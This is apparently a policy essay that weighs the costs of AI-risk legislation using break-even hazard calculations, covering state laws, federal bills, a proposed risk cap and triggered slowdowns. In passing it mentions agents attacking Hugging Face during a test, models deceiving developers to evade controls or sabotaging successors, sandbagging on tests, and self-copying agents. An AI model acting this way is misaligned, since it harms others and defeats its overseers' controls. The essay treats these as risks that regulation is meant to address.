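A legislator doesn't have to settle on one probability before she votes. She can take a particular measure, work out how high the risk would have to be for the measure to pay for itself, and ask whether she believes it is at least that high. This threshold is the measure's break-even hazard. It comes from the delay formula, with the expected benefit set equal to the cost:

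break-even hazard = annual cost ÷ (relative risk reduction × loss).

If the true hazard is above the threshold, the measure is worth having in expected-value terms. A decision-maker doesn't need to know how far above the threshold it is, which helps when informed estimates differ so much.

### Two measures and six estimates

The following examples use the earlier figure of $4,400 trillion for the loss of every American life, with illustrative costs and effects for each measure. A reporting and testing regime that costs $1 billion a year, about $3 per American, and removes 1 percent of the hazard breaks even at a hazard of about 1 in 44,000 a year. A slowdown that costs $500 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of US output, and removes 30 percent of the hazard breaks even at about 1 in 2,700 a year.

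The table shows how much each measure would be worth per year under the estimates from earlier sections.

| Estimate of the risk | Hazard per year | Reporting and testing (costs $1 billion) | Slowdown (costs $500 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% over ten years | 1 in 210 | $210 billion | $6.4 trillion |
| 1.7% over ten years | 1 in 580 | $75 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| 4.7% spread evenly to 2100 | 1 in 1,500 | $29 billion | $860 billion |
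| 1.7% spread evenly to 2100 | 1 in 4,300 | $10 billion | $310 billion |
| 0.38% spread evenly to 2100 (superforecasters) | 1 in 19,000 | $2.3 billion | $68 billion |
| 0.0001% by 2030 (superforecasters) | 1 in 8 million | $6 million | $170 million |

A sceptic who puts the hazard at 1 in 19,000 can support the reporting regime and oppose the slowdown without contradiction. At that hazard, even a slowdown that removed all of the danger would be worth only about $230 billion a year, less than half its cost. Both pooled estimates support both measures if the danger falls within ten years. But the 1.7 percent estimate no longer supports the slowdown if the danger is spread out to 2100, so legislators who agree on the total risk but disagree about its timing may vote differently.

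Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure for the years to 2030 shouldn't pay for either measure just to prevent extinction, but the cheaper one could still be worth its cost if it also prevents lesser catastrophes. If AI agents have a 10 percent chance each year of doing $500 billion of damage, as in the earlier example, removing 1 percent of that risk is worth $500 million a year. The regime would pay for itself if it removed 2 percent.

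An expensive measure should be compared with the next cheapest one as well as with doing nothing, because the case for it is weaker if the cheaper measure is effective. Moving from the reporting regime to the slowdown costs another $499 billion and removes another 29 percent of the hazard, so the extra step breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 2,600, almost the same as before. But if reporting and testing removed 20 percent of the hazard, the slowdown would add only 10 percentage points for its $499 billion and would break even at about 1 in 890.

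### When a measure does little or makes things worse

The relative risk reduction is still the weakest number in the calculation. If the reporting regime removes 0.1 percent of the hazard instead of 1 percent, its break-even rises to 1 in 4,400 and the sceptic should oppose it. At 0.01 percent, the break-even is 1 in 440, and only the highest estimate in the table justifies the regime. A measure with no effect has no break-even, because no level of risk would justify its cost.

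A measure that increases the risk does more harm the more dangerous AI is, so people with higher risk estimates have more reason to worry about a badly drafted law. A measure that raised the hazard by 1 percent would cause an expected loss of $2.3 billion a year at the sceptic's estimate and $210 billion a year at the highest estimate.

Usually nobody knows for certain whether the regime reduces or increases the hazard. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it removes 1 percent of the hazard and a 40 percent chance that it adds 1 percent. On average it removes 0.2 percent, so it breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 8,800.

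A testing law can easily have an effect close to zero. Khan reviewed a federal framework from June 2026 that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The rule would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. Reporting requirements have a similar weakness. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

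Private auditors may have the wrong incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. Paying these regulators only for catching unsafe companies tends to be self-defeating. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is and behave safely when it is thorough, so a good regulator catches few offenders and can't recover the cost of its better tools. The paper recommends paying private regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught. The government would need to be able to discover what they missed, so it would still need its own expertise.

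A federal law can also displace better state laws. The Great American AI Act might override all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If a $1 billion federal regime removed 1 percent of the hazard but replaced state laws that already removed 0.6 percent, its net effect would be 0.4 percent, so it would break even at about 1 in 18,000 and narrowly fail the sceptic's test. This arithmetic underlies Bullock's judgement that a good framework can be harmful on balance.

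### The laws and bills of late 2026

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | January 1, 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Only if enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Only if enacted |
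| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | If enacted, emergency orders almost at once and most other duties after 18 months |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Announced in September | If enacted, until a new regulator is in place |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Proposal by a nonprofit | Only after a law and a system of outside assessors exist |

The California and New York laws are the cheapest measures on the list. Both make large developers report critical safety incidents and publish their safety plans, a requirement Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted when comparing the bills. According to FPF, the states' definitions of such incidents generally require actual harm, such as a death or lost property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Reports of deception are more useful for extreme risk because they may give a warning before anyone is hurt.

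If compliance costs ten companies $1 million a year each, as assumed earlier, these laws are worth having at the sceptic's risk estimate of 1 in 19,000 even if they reduce the hazard by only one part in 23,000. At 1 in 8 million, they would have to reduce it by nearly 2 percent. Cost is therefore a weak objection for most people. A stronger objection is that publishing a plan may barely change how a company behaves, particularly if nobody checks, as in California.

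The EU's duties also cover model evaluations and technical documentation. The EU's Code of Practice invokes a mild version of the precautionary principle, which Winter and Bullock describe as weighing the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate. Based on the earlier estimate of half a million dollars in staff time per model, the EU's duties probably also cost far less than the $1 billion regime.

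The three federal proposals would go further. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify what companies do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on July 23, seven weeks after the draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counted later modifications towards the total, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have taken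 precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it. The bill resembles the illustrative reporting and testing regime, with an emergency power added.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Its cost would depend mostly on how quickly the regulator decides. If licensing delayed products enough to cost $50 billion a year, it would have to remove 22 percent of the hazard to satisfy the sceptic, but only about a quarter of 1 percent to satisfy someone who accepts a risk estimate of 4.7 percent over ten years. A release license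 also wouldn't cover harm that happens before a release decision, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The SAFE AI Act would address that gap by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or externally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican sponsor.

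The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act therefore covers a wide range of measures. Passing it would commit the country to testing and reporting, but a slowdown would follow only if CAISI used its power to impose one.

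Most of the bill's duties would start 18 months after enactment, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. If its ordinary testing and reporting removed 1 percent of the hazard, the wait would cost an expected $3.4 billion or so using the sceptic's risk estimate and about $320 billion using the highest one. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but would have to learn of the danger some other way until the evaluators arrived.

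The pause bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is at the far end of the range of proposed measures. Common Dreams reports that it would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body existed to set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. In a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the proposal, including 63 percent of Republicans. The poll shows that a pause is less of a fringe idea than it may sound, but it can't show that a pause would do more good than harm.

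A full halt that cost $1 trillion a year and removed 60 percent of the hazard would break even at 1 in 2,700, the same as the slowdown, because it would have twice the cost and twice the effect. If the cost tripled while the effect doubled, the break-even would be 1 in 1,800. Supporters of the pause also cannot control its length, which depends on how long the government takes to set up the new body. The permanent ban would keep blocking any medical advances superintelligence might have brought, even if researchers later found a way to make it safe.

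### A cap of 1 percent per company per month

The proposals so far specify what companies should do but don't limit the resulting risk. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested capping the risk itself, using the system of outside assessors mentioned earlier. The assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would require every company to keep the weighted average of the assessors' risk estimates below, for example, 1 percent a month.

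The 1 percent figure comes from the group's earlier example, in which such a regime cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. With three companies and 18 months, a risk of 1 percent per company per month compounds to about 42 percent. But regulation is supposed to lengthen that period, and over 30 months, three companies that always used their full allowance would run a 60 percent risk. The group says the risk would be lower in the early stages, so 1 percent is closer to an average than a maximum.

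This limit is very lenient by ordinary standards. The AI Futures Project itself compares it with aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies at the cap would together create a hazard of about 30 percent a year, about 800 times the level at which the slowdown breaks even. If the assessors believed the pooled estimate of 4.7 percent over ten years, the cap would restrict no company, because all of them would be far below it.

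An advantage of the cap is that people should expect it to slow development a great deal if they think AI is very dangerous, but only a little if they think it is fairly safe. It also rewards precautions that a general slowdown doesn't, such as withdrawing a model that has tried to sabotage its successor. But the cap depends on assessors producing the kind of estimate on which researchers currently disagree by factors of hundreds. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors, and warns that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

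For this reason the group would start with cruder rules that are easier to check. One is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. A company would gain little by disguising ordinary development as safety work, because its competitors would get the results too. A third rule would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

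The group thinks the government could impose some pacing today with almost no preparation. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown should start now, but all are confident that it should start around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. They all favor immediate trials, preferably in the form of a requirement to spend 5 to 20 percent of computing power on safety.

### Gan's test of whether such promises can hold

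A ceiling on risk wins support more easily if the government also promises not to fall too far behind China. Gan asks whether a regulator can make both promises at once. In the model, the risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard to about 1.6 percent per company, and the development deadline requires every AI capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The answer depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's central assumption is that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, getting the final model under the ceiling takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. So if research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both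 the ceiling and the deadline.

The company also has to develop the model, so meeting that minimum isn't enough. Gan therefore tests a rule under which a company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. Because it has more chips by then, it can put most of its computing power into safety research even while it develops the model. A company following this rule can keep both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any rule would work.

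At 69 percent, the rule leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This loss is badly distributed, because they receive nothing for the first 30 months.

The 75 percent, the 18 months and the effect of regulation are still the AI Futures Project's judgements. If all hazards in the model shrank until the full-speed risk was 5 percent, the same rule would reduce it to about 0.3 percent, and customers would still lose 13 percent of their services. Someone could gladly accept that loss to avoid a 75 percent risk but hesitate if the risk were 5 percent.

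If half of what researchers learn from today's AI becomes useless as models improve, the rule needs research to be more productive than it is under Gan's central assumption.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because the state hazard from each model in use builds up for longer. Limits on computing power that stretch development from 18 to 30 months would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do AI research with older models would raise it by 16.8. But a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the first model is fairly safe and the company would later have more chips and pass through the dangerous stages faster. The pause would help less, or even increase the risk, if rushing through those stages were disproportionately dangerous.

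If safety research disappoints, a fixed limit on computing power still lets AI arrive on schedule, but with more risk than the legislator who chose it hoped for, while a cap keeps the risk down but lengthens the delay. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes, one version of the cap delays development by 25 months, about twice as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

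### Powers prepared in advance

Legislators who can't agree on a slowdown may still agree to prepare for one. Winter and Bullock call their version of this "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but build expert institutions, give them flexible legal powers and make sure they receive the information they need. Winter and Bullock generally distrust early regulation, but they argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and badly once the danger becomes obvious.

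Several proposals fit this description. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill that followed the attack on Hugging Face would give the government standby authority to shut down or restrict risky models. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* supports public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and monitor its progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists measures meant to be worthwhile whether or not a slowdown proves necessary. The AI Futures Project wants the government to vet auditors and settle their access to companies before anyone needs them.

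These measures are cheap, so people with quite different risk estimates can support them. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they recommend spending "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the expense many times over. That may be true for someone who thinks transformative AI is close and dangerous. For the sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 19,000, spending $10 billion a year on preparation is worthwhile only if it removes more than 4 percent of the hazard, and an institution that only monitors AI probably won't remove that much.

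Congress could go further and pass a slowdown that takes effect only after a specified trigger. Suppose the trigger is the warning sign suggested earlier, an AI agent that copies itself to outside computers and pays to keep running there. The sceptic thinks this has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and that the hazard that year would then be 1 in 200. If she expects no danger without the trigger, her overall hazard is 1 in 20,000, far too low to justify an immediate slowdown. But a slowdown that starts only after the trigger has an expected cost of $5 billion a year and an expected benefit of $66 billion. A worried colleague might put the chance of the trigger at 50 percent and the hazard after it at 1 in 50. He would vote for the same law, because they disagree mainly about how likely the trigger is.

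The agreement depends on choosing a good trigger. If harmless incidents set it off one year in five and the total danger stays the same, the slowdown would cost an expected $100 billion a year, and the sceptic should oppose it. If half the danger comes without warning, she should still support the law, because its benefit falls only to $33 billion. In that case her colleague would want a slowdown now as well as the law, because by his estimates the law would leave half of a very large danger untouched.

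Another problem with a trigger based on test scores is that companies could train models to perform badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on the tested skills and by having AI systems review the companies' research. These checks require the access and staff that the preparatory laws are supposed to provide.

The trigger also has to come early enough. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. After about month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes matters worse, because the model already in use is so dangerous. The AI Futures Project adds that a government planning to wait for a milestone may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached that milestone after AI has passed the next one. A standby law would therefore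 have to specify in advance who decides that the trigger has occurred and how many days companies then have to comply.
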